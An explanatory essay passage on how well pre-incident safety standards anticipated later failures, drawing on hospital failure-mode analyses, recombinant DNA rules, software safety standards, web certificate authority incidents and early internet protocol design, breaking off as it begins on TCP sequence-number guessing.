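# How well technical safety standards written before any real incident fit the failures that followed

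## How the fit between a standard and later failures can be measured

A technical safety standard is a written set of requirements meant to keep a product or system from causing harm, whether through accidents or attacks. Industry groups, international bodies and governments write such standards, some of them voluntary and some legally binding. When a committee drafts one before the technology has caused serious harm, it has to guess how the technology will fail, and later incidents show how good the guesses were.

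Judging a standard against later failures means deciding, for each failure, what the standard's authors had done about it beforehand. Take an invented case. A committee writes a safety standard for motorised garage doors before any such door has hurt anyone. Some years later a door starts to close on a child lying across the threshold. Depending on what the committee wrote and what builders did with it, the event belongs under one of five outcomes:

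- Foreseen and prevented. The standard requires a light beam across the opening that sends the door back up when something blocks it. The child blocks the beam and the door reverses.
- Foreseen but safeguard unused. The standard requires the beam, but the installer never connected it.
- Foreseen but safeguard inadequate. The beam works, but it runs at knee height and the child is lying underneath it.
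- Left out of scope. The standard covers only doors sold with a motor, and this owner had added a motor to an old door.
- Not foreseen. The committee worried about fire and electric shock, and nobody on it thought of the closing door as a danger.

A false alarm is a requirement that guards against a hazard that would never have caused an incident, so there is no incident to examine. Suppose the committee also required metal shielding in case stray radio signals started the motor. The requirement was a false alarm if no signal would ever have started the motor, with or without the shielding. In practice, the main difficulty is determining what would have happened without it.

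Two ratios turn such verdicts into numbers:

share of incidents foreseen = incidents of a listed type ÷ all incidents

share of listed hazards that materialised = listed hazards that turn up in at least one incident ÷ all listed hazards

Neither the share of incidents foreseen nor the share of listed hazards that materialised means much alone. The share of incidents foreseen counts the disconnected beam and the badly placed one the same way, although they need quite different remedies. It also omits successes, because a failure that a safeguard stops usually produces no incident report. A standard whose safeguards stopped every failure on its list would score zero, since the only incidents left would be ones it had not listed. In the share of listed hazards that materialised, a hazard that a safeguard eliminated looks the same as one that never existed. A committee can also raise the share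 of incidents foreseen by listing everything it can think of, but this usually lowers the share of listed hazards that materialise.

### Hazard lists checked against hospital incidents

The most direct evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers have compared incident reports with hazard analyses, which are structured attempts to list in advance how a process could cause harm. The hazard analysis is usually a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team maps a process step by step and lists how each step could go wrong. It then scores each failure mode for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores into a "risk priority number". Drafters of a standard need a similar list, but hospital teams have an easier job because they analyse services they already run.

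Such comparisons are scarce, because most trials of the method test only whether staff can use it. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026) had teams in a Finnish children's department assess eight processes, and judged the method suitable based on the 59 failure modes found and 52 corrective actions planned.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the failures that hospital teams listed as possible with recorded incidents. In 2009 two teams at two English teaching hospitals separately analysed how staff prescribed, gave and monitored the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then searched the hospitals' database for incidents with either drug between January 2006 and January 2009. They found 52 and kept 22, excluding those that involved, for example, children, dialysis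 patients or continuous infusions. Thirteen of the 22, or 59%, were of types the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common failure in the records, which neither team had listed. The remaining two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body.

Twenty-two incidents are too few for a precise estimate. A 95% confidence interval contains every true share p that could plausibly have produced 13 out of 22, meaning every p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 0.591, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/22). Solving for p gives a midpoint of (13 + 1.92)/(22 + 3.84) = 0.577 and a margin of 0.190, so the interval runs from 39% to 77%. (The exact binomial method gives 36% to 79%.) The data are therefore about as consistent with a method that misses most incidents as with one that misses a quarter. Even this range is probably too narrow, because the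 formula treats the incidents as independent and seven of the nine misses are the same failure.

The teams' probability scores did little better. The teams expected most of the listed failures at least once a month, while the staff who reported matching incidents mostly expected a repeat about once a year. The one failure the teams expected every three or four days appeared in the database as "rare". Shebl and colleagues saw little relationship between the scores and the reported frequencies. Some of that gap may reflect unreported incidents, so it does not prove that the teams guessed badly.

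Three radiotherapy departments have made similar comparisons. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes a UK cancer centre where a team of seven agreed on a list of 36 failure modes for lung treatment. The team had not anticipated 13 of the 38 incidents that staff had reported over two years. *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2015) compared 63 failure modes with 33 near-misses in the United States and found that 13 of the near-misses were missing from the list. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) used reports collected over 15 months at a German university hospital. Of the 133 reports relevant to the analysis, 91 matched a failure mode already on the list.

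| Study | Incidents foreseen | Share (95% interval) | Listed hazards that materialised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shebl and colleagues | 13 of 22 | 59% (39–77%) | no count given |
| Yang and colleagues | 20 of 33 | 61% (44–75%) | 20 of 63 (32%) |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 25 of 38 | 66% (50–79%) | no count given |
| Kornek and colleagues | 91 of 133 | 68% (60–76%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |

Although the results agree closely, the details of the studies give reason not to apply the "about 60%" figure to standards in general. The studies do show a useful pattern, which is that teams overlooked failures to act. Of the 13 unexpected problems at the UK centre, six were delays, three involved appointment times and two were weekly images that staff failed to take. Gilmore and Rowbottom noticed that their team had talked mainly about wrong actions and hardly at all about omissions. The omitted antibiotic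 doses fit the same pattern.

It is less clear whether teams at least catch the serious failures. Yang and colleagues rated the failures their list had missed as significantly less severe than the ones it contained. Yet an earlier conference abstract on the same comparison, *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), reports that three of the 13 missed events were rated severe or critical in the department's own system. In Germany the original list covered five of six adverse events but only 17 of 31 near-misses, and six events are too few to support a conclusion.

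A hazard may also be listed but get little attention. The UK team gave "wrong patient treated" the top severity score of 10, but scored it 2 for probability and 2 for detection. Multiplying the three scores gave 40, which ranked it 31st out of 36. Shebl and colleagues point out that this multiplication is unsound because the scores only show order. A severity score of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad.

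Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, tested whether two methods would identify the same risks. They ran two workshops on the same blood-thinner clinic on the same day, with the same facilitators, the same map of tasks and five matched participants in each. A two-hour structured "what if" session produced 61 risks, and a six-hour session using a healthcare version of FMEA produced 72. If partial matches count as half, each method found about a third of the risks the other found. None of the 12 risks rated most serious in the longer session had a full match in the shorter one.

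Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate how many risks both groups had missed, with a method zoologists use to count animals. One group listed 61 risks and the other 72, with about 23 in common. If the lists were independent, the total number of risks is roughly (62 × 73)/(23 + 1) − 1, or 190 to the nearest ten. The two groups together found about 110, which leaves about 80 that neither listed. The estimate assumes that every risk is equally easy to notice. If some are more obvious than others, both groups are more likely to list those, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

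The shared map left further gaps because it covered only what the clinic itself controlled. Both lists therefore largely omitted handovers to family doctors and other services, where earlier investigations had located the most serious risks. Someone had set this boundary before the workshop began, so more careful work during the workshop would not have closed the gaps.

### Why the counts mislead

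Broad labels are the easiest way to make a hazard list look more predictive than it is. In the German study, 68 of the 91 successful matches fell under a single entry, an organ at risk that was "missing, incorrectly labelled or contoured". Without that entry, the share of events foreseen drops from 68% to 35% (23 of 65), and among near-misses it drops from 17 of 31 to 3 of 17. The entry may have been a good one, but the headline figure measures how often one common slip recurred and is a poor guide to the range of failures the team foresaw.

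Whether a listed hazard matches an incident also depends on opinion. When two of the researchers in the clinic study independently compared their lists, their agreement scored 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they had to add a category for partial matches. In the garage door example, "door closes on a person" covers the child under the beam, but "person standing in the doorway" does not, so the wording determines whether the same accident is classed as "safeguard inadequate" or "not foreseen". A reasonable rule is to give credit only where the listed hazard would have led a competent designer towards a safeguard against the incident.

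Hindsight also tends to make the fit look closer. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how an episode had ended rated that ending as more predictable than did people who didn't know. Someone who reads an accident report and then opens the old standard will likewise tend to find a sentence that seems to cover the accident. The hospital studies have a similar problem. The antibiotic incidents happened before the hazard lists were written, so team members could have remembered some of them, and the facilitator at the UK cancer centre drafted the list partly from old risk assessments. Only Kornek and colleagues clearly fixed their list before the incidents occurred. But their reporting screen offered the listed failure modes as buttons, which makes a match more likely, although the researchers also saw hurried staff skip long menus and file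 a "new issue".

Under-reporting is a bigger problem than either. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) estimated that hospitals' incident reporting systems caught 14% of the harm done to patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people (*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*). HHS OIG's later *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* also counted other surveillance systems and still found half the events missing. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, staff had not thought of 46% of the missed events as harm, putting them down to known complications or side effects.

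Reports sent outside the hospital are even less complete. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had reported five of the 15 captured events in its sample that they were required to report to outside authorities. Direct observation gives the lowest reporting rates. *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, by Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, found incident reports for 36 of 11,302 prescribing errors at two Australian children's hospitals. It found none for the 2,883 errors that researchers watched staff make while giving drugs, 144 of which harmed a child.

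Under-reporting distorts the measured share of incidents that a standard foresaw when staff report foreseen and unforeseen types at different rates. If they report one incident in ten regardless of type, the share stays about right and only the sample shrinks. If they report foreseen types r times as readily as unforeseen ones, the recorded odds that an incident was foreseen are r times the true odds. With a true share of one half and r = 2, the records show two thirds. The ratio r could plausibly exceed 1, since people notice what they have a name for. Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, publish their incident reports, which helps outsiders check the count but does not remove this bias.

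The share of failures that an analysis missed depends on the denominator. Yang and colleagues write that their analysis missed 17% of failures, which is 13 misses divided by the 76 failures either listed or reported. Dividing by the 33 events that occurred gives 39%. Kornek and colleagues later cite this result incorrectly, reporting the 13 missed events as the number identified out of 33. Incident counts also need a measure of use, so 34 German reports about treatment delivery can be interpreted only alongside the 58,313 treatment sessions they came from. A standard adopted worldwide will have more incidents recorded under it than one that nobody follows, regardless of how well it anticipated failures.

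### When no harm follows

Fit is hardest to measure for hazards that never appear in incident reports. Twelve of the 23 failure modes on the German list had no reports in 15 months. Kornek and colleagues had expected eight of these to occur once a year or less, so the period may have been too short. For the other four, they concede that they cannot tell whether the safeguards worked or failures went unreported.

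The US guidelines for research with recombinant DNA, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another, raise the same problem on a larger scale. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued them in 1976. Biologists had called for a partial pause in 1974 and debated safeguards at Asilomar in California in 1975, before the technique had made anyone ill. One fear was that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and graded the rest by conjectured danger. They set four levels of laboratory containment and, for riskier work, required bacteria bred to die outside the laboratory. No known outbreak followed, and the NIH relaxed the rules in stages from the end of 1978.

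The absence of illness could mean that containment worked or that there was little to contain. It does very little to show which explanation is right, because it is about equally likely under both. If the danger was real and containment nearly perfect, the chance of seeing no outbreak was close to 1, and if there was no danger, it was 1.

Observing what happens without a safeguard can help distinguish a false alarm from a safeguard that worked. After the 1976 rules were relaxed, far more laboratories did the work under lighter containment, still without a known outbreak. NIH scientists also tested a feared route directly in the late 1970s by feeding mice live bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and the mice did not become infected. Together, these findings make "false alarm" the better verdict for ordinary experiments, but they do not settle the question for the experiments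 that the 1976 rules prohibited.

### Whether software safety standards work

Software safety standards add a further difficulty, because most of their requirements concern how people develop the software and only indirectly how the product might hurt someone. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a report on a 2014 workshop about this problem, the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway write that little is known about whether such standards work, or even what working would mean. Yet people commonly argue that software is fit for an aircraft or a car because it conforms to a recognised standard. Graydon and Holloway describe relying on a standard in this way as an experiment, which is unplanned if nobody collects the right data.

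Graydon and Holloway are not convinced by aviation's good safety record, which defenders of the standards cite as evidence. Careful firms may both follow the standard and build safe software, in which case their care may explain the safety. Serious accidents are also too rare for useful statistics, standards are revised, and some assessors are more lenient than others. Defect records might help, but the companies that hold them fear that sharing them would help competitors or invite lawsuits.

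People also mean different things when they say a standard "works". It might reduce uncertainty about how software will behave, make particular mistakes rarer, keep incompetent developers out, or give certifiers grounds for demanding changes. Fit, meaning the match between the failures a standard addressed and the incidents that came later, is mainly relevant to whether the standard makes particular mistakes rarer. An assessor could still save lives by using a poorly fitting standard to hold back a bad design, while a standard with an excellent fit could save nobody if developers ignored it.

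Daniels, a workshop participant, observed in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014) that 22 years after this aviation software standard was published, there were still no public experimental data on its effect. The standard grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to Level E, where it would not matter. Daniels suggested having one team check existing open-source software to Level D, while another checked it to Level C and then added the work for B and A. Comparing the defects found with the effort spent would show how much each level helps. An earlier analysis that Daniels quotes found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B code, which gives some reason to doubt that the extra work for Level A helps.

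McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, considers it infeasible to tie standards to accident rates, and would instead test whether a standard's stricter levels remove more uncertainty than its laxer ones. Experts could try this on paper, then researchers could run an experiment, perhaps with students, and finally use company data. McDermid suspects that some standards, such as the European one for railway software, would fail. Wiels (2014), in *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards*, proposes the most demanding test, a mathematical proof that any software which conforms to a standard is correct. She does not claim that anyone could complete the proof, but suggests that trying to state the theorem would reveal what a standard assumes. Even a successful proof would not show that the software is safe, since correct software does what its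 specification says, and the specification may be dangerous.

The most pessimistic paper, *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* (2014), draws on cases from conformity assessment, the audits, tests and certifications that check whether a developer followed a standard. Because of confidentiality agreements, it could describe these cases only vaguely. It concludes that there is little hope of establishing at delivery that a system is fit for safe use. It holds that only use can establish this, though better standards could make finding out much cheaper.

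## Web certificates: trusting the issuers to follow the rules

A certificate lets a browser check that the server it has reached belongs to the website in the address bar. The method relies on pairs of keys. The holder of a private key can make digital signatures, and anyone with the matching public key can check them, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. In outline:

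1. The website's operator generates a key pair, keeps the private key on the server and sends the public key to a certificate authority.
2. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain name, for example by asking for a particular file to appear on the site.
3. The authority signs a short file, the certificate, which ties the domain name to the public key between two dates.
4. When a browser connects, the server sends the certificate and proves that it holds the private key by signing fresh data.
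5. The browser checks the name, the dates and the authority's signature. It often has to follow a chain of signatures upwards until it reaches a "root" certificate that the maker of the browser or operating system installed in advance.

Any issuer on the browser's list can vouch for any website unless the site's owner takes extra precautions, so an attacker only needs to fool or break into the most careless issuer.

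### What the early standards expected to fail

The format dates from X.509, which an international telecommunications body published as part of *The Directory* (1988), a plan for a worldwide electronic directory. The web did not yet exist. In the notation of X.509, the certificate of a user A is

CA«A» = CA{SN, AI, CA, A, Ap, TA}

The braces mean that the authority, CA, has signed the contents, which are a serial number, the signing algorithm, the names of the authority and the user, the user's public key and the period of validity. Any later change invalidates the signature, so the drafters called certificates "unforgeable" and saw no need to guard the directory that stored them.

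This protects against everyone except the issuer. An authority that signs a false statement produces a certificate that passes every check. X.509 deals with that possibility through its definition of trust, under which one entity trusts a second when it assumes that the second "will behave exactly as the first entity expects". Users "must be certain" that they can trust the authority to create only valid certificates, but the definition gives them no way to become certain. The drafters did plan for leaked private keys. They noted that proof of identity depends on the user keeping the key secret, and they made each issuer responsible for a dated list of the certificates it had withdrawn, now known as a certificate revocation list.

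*Privacy Enhancement for Internet Electronic Mail* (Kent, 1993) turned this framework into working rules for secure email. Kent's two main reasons for revoking a certificate are that someone may have stolen the private key or that the holder has changed affiliation, for example by leaving an employer. Mail software had to check every certificate against the issuer's current list and warn the user if it could not get that list. The 1988 lists showed when they were issued but not whether a newer list existed, so Kent added the date of the next scheduled issue. There was still no system-wide way to announce an emergency revocation between scheduled issues.

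Kent's rules also limited what issuers could do. A single root, run under the Internet Society, stood at the top, and an ordinary issuer could certify only names beneath its own, as when a company certifies its staff. Mail software had to reject any other certificate, so a Dutch company could not have certified Google. Kent introduced the limit largely to prevent two parties from having the same name. It therefore shows little foresight about bad issuers, though it would have limited the harm they could do. Kent called protecting issuers' own keys critical but expected only some of the supervising bodies to impose strict requirements. The scheme never caught on, and the browser makers of the mid-1990s adopted X.509 certificates without the limit on names.

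By the end of that decade, selling certificates was a business. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate Policy and Certification Practices Framework* (Chokhani and Ford, 1999) listed the topics that an issuer's policy might cover but set no minimum for any of them. It left each user to judge how far to trust an issuer. Its example was an airline association with two grades of certificate, one that any listed employee got automatically and one that required taking a badge to the security office. That could work in an industry whose members configure their own software to require the right grade. But a shopper's browser treated nearly all certificates alike, and hardly any shopper would read an issuer's policy.

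### What failed instead

On 29 and 30 January 2001, VeriSign, a major certificate authority, issued two certificates in the name "Microsoft Corporation" to someone who falsely claimed to work there, according to Microsoft's *Erroneous VeriSign-Issued Digital Certificates Pose Spoofing Hazard* (2001). They were code-signing certificates, which vouch for the origin of software, not for a website. VeriSign revoked the certificates after discovering the mistake in an audit that March, which IT World Canada reported in *VeriSign issues false Microsoft digital certificates*.

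The revocation had no effect, because VeriSign's code-signing certificates did not include the address where software could find the revocation list. Microsoft blamed this omission and said its own products supported the standard procedure. But its update also had to turn on revocation checking for software publishers' certificates in Internet Explorer, so a correct address alone would probably not have protected most users. Microsoft had to write the update for every version of Windows released since 1995. The update contained a built-in list of the two certificates, and installing most of the Windows and Internet Explorer versions then on sale would disable it. Microsoft knew of no case of anyone using the certificates. Of the five outcomes, the deception of the issuer fits "left out of scope", because X.509 was written on the assumption that issuers would not make such errors, and the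 failed revocation fits "foreseen but safeguard unused".

The 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer that also supplied the Dutch government, did far more damage. According to Serrano, Hadan and Camp's *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, investigators found weak administrator passwords, unpatched software, servers without antivirus protection and no separation between the systems that issued different kinds of certificate. In June and July, intruders used these weaknesses to create at least 531 false certificates. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion but failed to stop it and did not tell the browser makers. Almost all the status queries about the false certificates came from Iran, which suggests that someone there was using them to read other people's traffic. The security firm Fox-IT counted around 300,000 internet addresses that had encountered the false Google certificate.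 That certificate came to light at the end of August, after a Gmail user in Iran saw a warning in Chrome, which Google had programmed to expect particular keys on its own sites.

Revocation could not repair this damage either, because a revocation list identifies certificates by serial number and DigiNotar had no complete record of what the intruders had signed. The browser makers therefore removed DigiNotar's roots, which also invalidated its legitimate certificates, and the company went bankrupt in September. Serrano and colleagues find it strange that a firm in this state had passed its audits. They also say that it complied with the industry's Baseline Requirements, but this must be a mistake, because issuers and browser makers did not adopt those requirements until that November.

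Symantec, which had bought VeriSign's certificate business in 2010, issued improper certificates without being attacked. In 2015 Google found a certificate that a Symantec subsidiary had issued without the domain owner's consent. Symantec admitted to 23 such certificates, which its staff had created for testing. After Google looked further, Symantec raised its count to 164 certificates for 76 real domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains. More problems emerged in 2017, some at partner companies that issued certificates on Symantec's behalf. Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, then decided to phase out trust in Symantec's roots, and Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert.

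Meanwhile revocation, the safeguard that the early standards relied on most, had largely stopped working. Revocation lists grew long, so issuers also offered an online service that browsers could use to check a single certificate. Browser makers had to decide what to do when the service didn't respond. Blocking the page would make websites unreachable whenever an issuer's server failed. Most let the page load instead, generally without the warning that Kent had required. This defeated the purpose of the check, since an attacker who can intercept a connection can usually block the check too. In 2012 the Google engineer Adam Langley compared these checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Chrome soon dropped most of them by default and relied instead on a short list of revoked certificates that Google sends to browsers.

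The drafters did foresee stolen keys, and the early standards explained how an issuer should publish a revocation, but not who should pay for it. This gap mattered in 2014, when a bug called Heartbleed let attackers read private keys from the memory of many web servers, and site owners had to revoke certificates in large numbers. An issuer called StartCom gave certificates away but charged for revoking them, so its customers had a reason to leave exposed keys in use.

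### What 379 incidents show

Serrano and colleagues examined more than 1,300 reports and kept 379 incidents, one from 2001 and the rest from 2008 to January 2019. They took 348 of them from Bugzilla, the public tracker in which Mozilla records faults by issuers. The others came from Google's and Mozilla's security blogs, issuers' disclosures, academic work and industry presentations. The researchers excluded cases where they could not tell from the evidence whether the issuer was at fault. They classified the 379 incidents by type, cause, year and issuer, and noted whether the issuer had reported itself, which happened in only 67 cases.

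The most common type, with 146 incidents or 38.5%, was a certificate with a field that broke the rules, such as a wrong or missing entry. Faulty revocation services followed with 39. The study lists only 12 incidents as actual rogue certificates, meaning certificates in the hands of someone with no right to them, and 11 as break-ins. For a separate analysis the researchers gathered 33 incidents in which an issuer had issued a rogue certificate or might have done so. The causes of those 33 look very different:

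| Cause | All 379 incidents | 33 actual or possible rogue-certificate incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software bugs | 91 (24%) | 9 (27%) |
| Issuer misread or did not know the rule | 69 (18%) | 1 (3%) |
| Business decision or testing | 52 (14%) | 3 (9%) |
| Human error | 37 (10%) | 0 |
| Faulty internal procedure | 29 (8%) | 0 |
| Poor checks on applicants | 24 (6%) | 15 (45%) |
| Weak security controls | 15 (4%) | 5 (15%) |
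| Other or unknown | 62 (16%) | 0 |

The right-hand column matters more to a website's users, because a rogue certificate lets its holder impersonate a site, while a misspelt company name in a certificate rarely hurts anyone. Poor checks on applicants and weak security caused a tenth of all incidents but 20 of the 33 most dangerous ones.

In the 52 incidents classed as business decisions, the researchers judged that the issuer knew the rule and broke it anyway. WoSign, a Chinese issuer, backdated certificates to get round a January 2016 ban on an outdated algorithm. In 2012 Trustwave admitted that it had sold a company a certificate with an issuer's powers so that the company could inspect its own staff's encrypted traffic. Deliberate rule-breaking, which X.509 excluded by defining issuers as trusted, accounts for about one in seven incidents.

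These shares depend heavily on where the incidents came from. Mozilla's tracker exists to enforce rules, so it mostly records breaches of rules, and some breaches are much easier to find than others. Of the 146 field errors, 118 date from 2017 or later, when researchers had public logs of certificates and free programs that checked them automatically. Total incidents tripled from 45 in 2016 to 135 in 2017, and better detection probably explains much of that. If outsiders were five times as likely to find a field error as any other fault, correcting for that would reduce the 146 field errors to about 29, or 11% of an adjusted total of 262 incidents.

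The tracker is misleading in other ways too. Each report counts once, so DigiNotar's 531 false certificates carry the same weight as a single mistyped field. The recorded causes often come from the issuers themselves, and Serrano and colleagues suspect that some issuers claimed ignorance of a rule as an excuse. Coverage is also uneven. In early 2019 Mozilla accepted 155 root certificates while Microsoft listed 388, and an issuer that Firefox did not accept had less reason to appear in Mozilla's records. The researchers counted only faults by issuers and their auditors, so the study leaves out the revocation checks that browsers skipped.

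DigiCert's roots have the most incidents in the table, with 60, but only 12 arose at DigiCert itself. The others arose at firms whose certificates depended on its roots. DigiCert had 12.6 million unexpired certificates in March 2019, while Let's Encrypt, a free and highly automated issuer, had 92.3 million and only seven incidents. Reports have continued, and Abbott, Blasio and colleagues (2025) collected 597 from the same tracker for the period up to December 2021.

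### What two outsiders saw in 2000

A year before VeriSign's mistake, the security specialists Carl Ellison and Bruce Schneier published "Ten Risks of PKI". PKI stands for public key infrastructure, the system of keys, certificates and issuers. Neither author worked for an issuer, and they asked whether each part of the system served security or only profit. The table compares their ten questions, slightly shortened, with later events, most of which Serrano and colleagues describe.

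| Question in the essay | Later record | Treatment in the early standards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Whom do we trust, and for what? | Browsers accepted DigiNotar's word about Google | Kent limited the names an issuer could certify, but web browsers did not |
| 2. Who is using my key? | Heartbleed exposed servers' private keys | The main worry, with revocation as the safeguard |
| 3. How secure is the verifying computer? | Kazakhstan's government tried to make citizens install its own root | Assumed that the installed root was genuine |
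| 4. Which John Robinson is he? | Little trouble, because domain names are unique | Required unique names |
| 5. Is the issuer an authority on what it certifies? | WoSign gave a certificate for github.com to a user who controlled one subdomain | Left mostly to issuers' policies |
| 6. Is the user part of the design? | Fraudulent sites obtained valid certificates and showed the usual padlock | Kent made mail software show the certified name, with no web equivalent |
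| 7. Does a separate agent check applicants? | An agent of the issuer Comodo sold a mozilla.com certificate in 2008 without any check | Allowed, with conditions left to policy |
| 8. How did the issuer identify the holder? | VeriSign believed a false Microsoft employee | Left to issuers' policies |
| 9. How secure are the issuer's practices? | A Malaysian issuer signed 22 certificates with weak 512-bit keys, and attackers used them to sign malware | Left to issuers' policies |
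| 10. Why use certificate authorities at all? | Incidents cannot settle this | Taken for granted |

As with the hospital lists, a warning earns credit only if it would have led a competent designer to a safeguard. Questions 5, 7, 8 and 9 easily meet that test. In question 9, Ellison and Schneier asked whether issuers chose one-year lifetimes out of habit, whether anyone consulted revocation lists, and why some vendors still supported 512-bit keys. All three became real problems. The standards touched on these matters but left them to each issuer, which had a commercial reason to be lenient. Questions 1 and 6 are broader, and almost any later fraud could be said to fit them. Question 10 is mainly about companies that bought certificates hoping to get a single login for all their systems. Single login later came largely from other protocols, including some built on OAuth, a standard for delegated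 access.

The essay has gaps too, since none of its ten questions deals squarely with an outsider breaking into an issuer, which is how the worst incident happened. Ellison and Schneier asked what harm it would do to let servers without certificates use encryption, and answered "None". The interception in Iran is a counterexample, because whoever was reading Gmail traffic would not have needed DigiNotar's signature if browsers had readily accepted uncertified servers. The essay is well known partly because it aged well, so its record is weak evidence of how outside critics do in general.

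### How browser makers and issuers repaired the rules

The Baseline Requirements of 2011, written by the CA/Browser Forum, a body of issuers and browser makers, made many of the optional topics of 1999 mandatory. They took effect in July 2012. An issuer must confirm that the applicant controls each domain, use keys of a minimum strength, respect a maximum lifetime, revoke faulty certificates by a deadline and undergo regular audits. The audits are a weak point, because an auditor whose report gets an issuer removed from browsers loses a client. Serrano and colleagues mainly blamed the auditor in seven of the 379 incidents. Mozilla stopped accepting audits from the Hong Kong office that had audited WoSign.

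The written rules gave outsiders no way to see certificates that an issuer had signed in secret. Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers published in 2013, makes issuers disclose the certificates they sign. The issuer sends a certificate's contents to public logs before issuing it, and each log returns a signed timestamp that commits the log's operator to publishing the entry. The issuer attaches the timestamps to the certificate, and the browser rejects a certificate that lacks them. Domain owners can then search the logs for certificates they never requested.

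The design also limits how much anyone must trust the log operators. A log computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of every entry, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one value remains. Changing or deleting an old entry would change that final value. To prove that a certificate is in a log of n entries, the operator supplies about log₂ n hashes, or about 30 for a billion certificates.

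Serrano and colleagues point out that logging is reactive, and that an attacker who controls an issuer can avoid the logs. That objection is much weaker when a browser requires timestamps from the logs. Chrome has required them for all newly issued certificates since 2018, but Firefox followed only in 2025. Somebody also has to read the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian issuer, Fina, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, the internet company that runs a widely used service at that address. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them until September 2025. The danger was limited because only Microsoft's products accepted them by default.

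Browser makers enforce the rules, each through a "root programme" in which it decides which issuers to accept. They removed DigiNotar within days, but Symantec was so large that Chrome took until October 2018 to drop its last old certificates. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would reject new certificates from Entrust, which had delayed revoking more than 26,000 faulty ones, according to daily.dev. Chrome's makers took the same step against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and NetLock of Hungary in 2025. Serrano and colleagues call the browser makers "judge, jury and executioner", but add that a browser that rejects an issuer on its own may lose users when websites stop working, so a badly behaved issuer can survive if the browser makers disagree.

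Browser makers have also pushed through shorter certificate lifetimes. In 2019 most issuers voting in the forum opposed a cut from 825 to 398 days, but Apple imposed it anyway by announcing that its products would reject longer certificates. In April 2025 the forum approved a further Apple proposal, with no issuer voting against it. The limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and remains there as of December 2026. It is due to fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029, when issuers will also have to recheck a domain after ten days. Since March 2025 issuers have also had to run an automatic check for errors before signing a certificate, which should prevent many of the mistakes in certificate fields that dominate the 379 incidents.

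Short certificate lifetimes partly make up for the failure of revocation. Kent had already observed in 1993 that a longer validity period makes it more likely that someone will steal the key before the certificate expires. If a thief takes a key at a random moment and browsers never learn of the revocation, the key stays useful for half the certificate's lifetime on average. That was 199 days under the old limit, is 100 days now, and will be about 24 days in 2029. Shorter lifetimes also require more frequent renewal, which site owners will have to automate, and a failed renewal takes the site offline.

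*The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*, an essay on a security practitioner's website, credits observability, short-lived credentials and active enforcement with keeping the system from collapsing. The DigiNotar case suggests that short lifetimes help least against a rogue issuer. The intruders created the false Google certificate on 10 July 2011, and DigiNotar revoked it 50 days later, on 29 August. A 47-day limit on certificate lifetimes would have ended the interception only three days earlier. Compulsory logging would have given Google a chance to see the certificate in July.

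## Internet protocols: attacks foreseen, defences left unused

Websites need certificates because the underlying network does not verify who is at the other end. Data travels across the internet in packets, each labelled with the numerical address of the machine that sent it. The sending machine fills in this address itself, and the early protocols had no way to check it.

The Internet Protocol (IP) carries single packets. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) uses them to provide a reliable connection, numbering the data so that the receiver can put it in order and detect gaps. Networks use routing protocols to exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into addresses.

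The people who designed the early internet protocols worried mainly about unreliable equipment. The 1981 TCP specification starts each connection from a fresh sequence number so that a delayed packet from an old connection cannot be mistaken for part of a new one. It does not address forged packets. Routers generally accepted whatever routes their neighbours announced, and a machine looking up a name accepted the first reply that seemed to match its question. This was reasonable on a small research network whose users were mostly friendly.

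TCP did not guarantee the sender's identity, but programmers soon relied on it to identify senders. Berkeley Unix, a widely used operating system of the 1980s, let users run commands on another machine without a password if the request came from an address on that machine's list of trusted computers. This use of addresses had not been approved in any official standard.

### Guessing a sequence number

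A TCP connection opens with three messages:

1. The client asks to connect and gives a starting number of its own, x.
2. The server replies to the client's address, acknowledging x and giving its own starting number, y.
3. The client acknowledges y, and data can flow.

An attacker who forges the address of a trusted machine can send the first and third messages but never sees the reply, which goes to the trusted machine. The attacker must therefore guess y, a 32-bit number with about 4.3 billion possible values.

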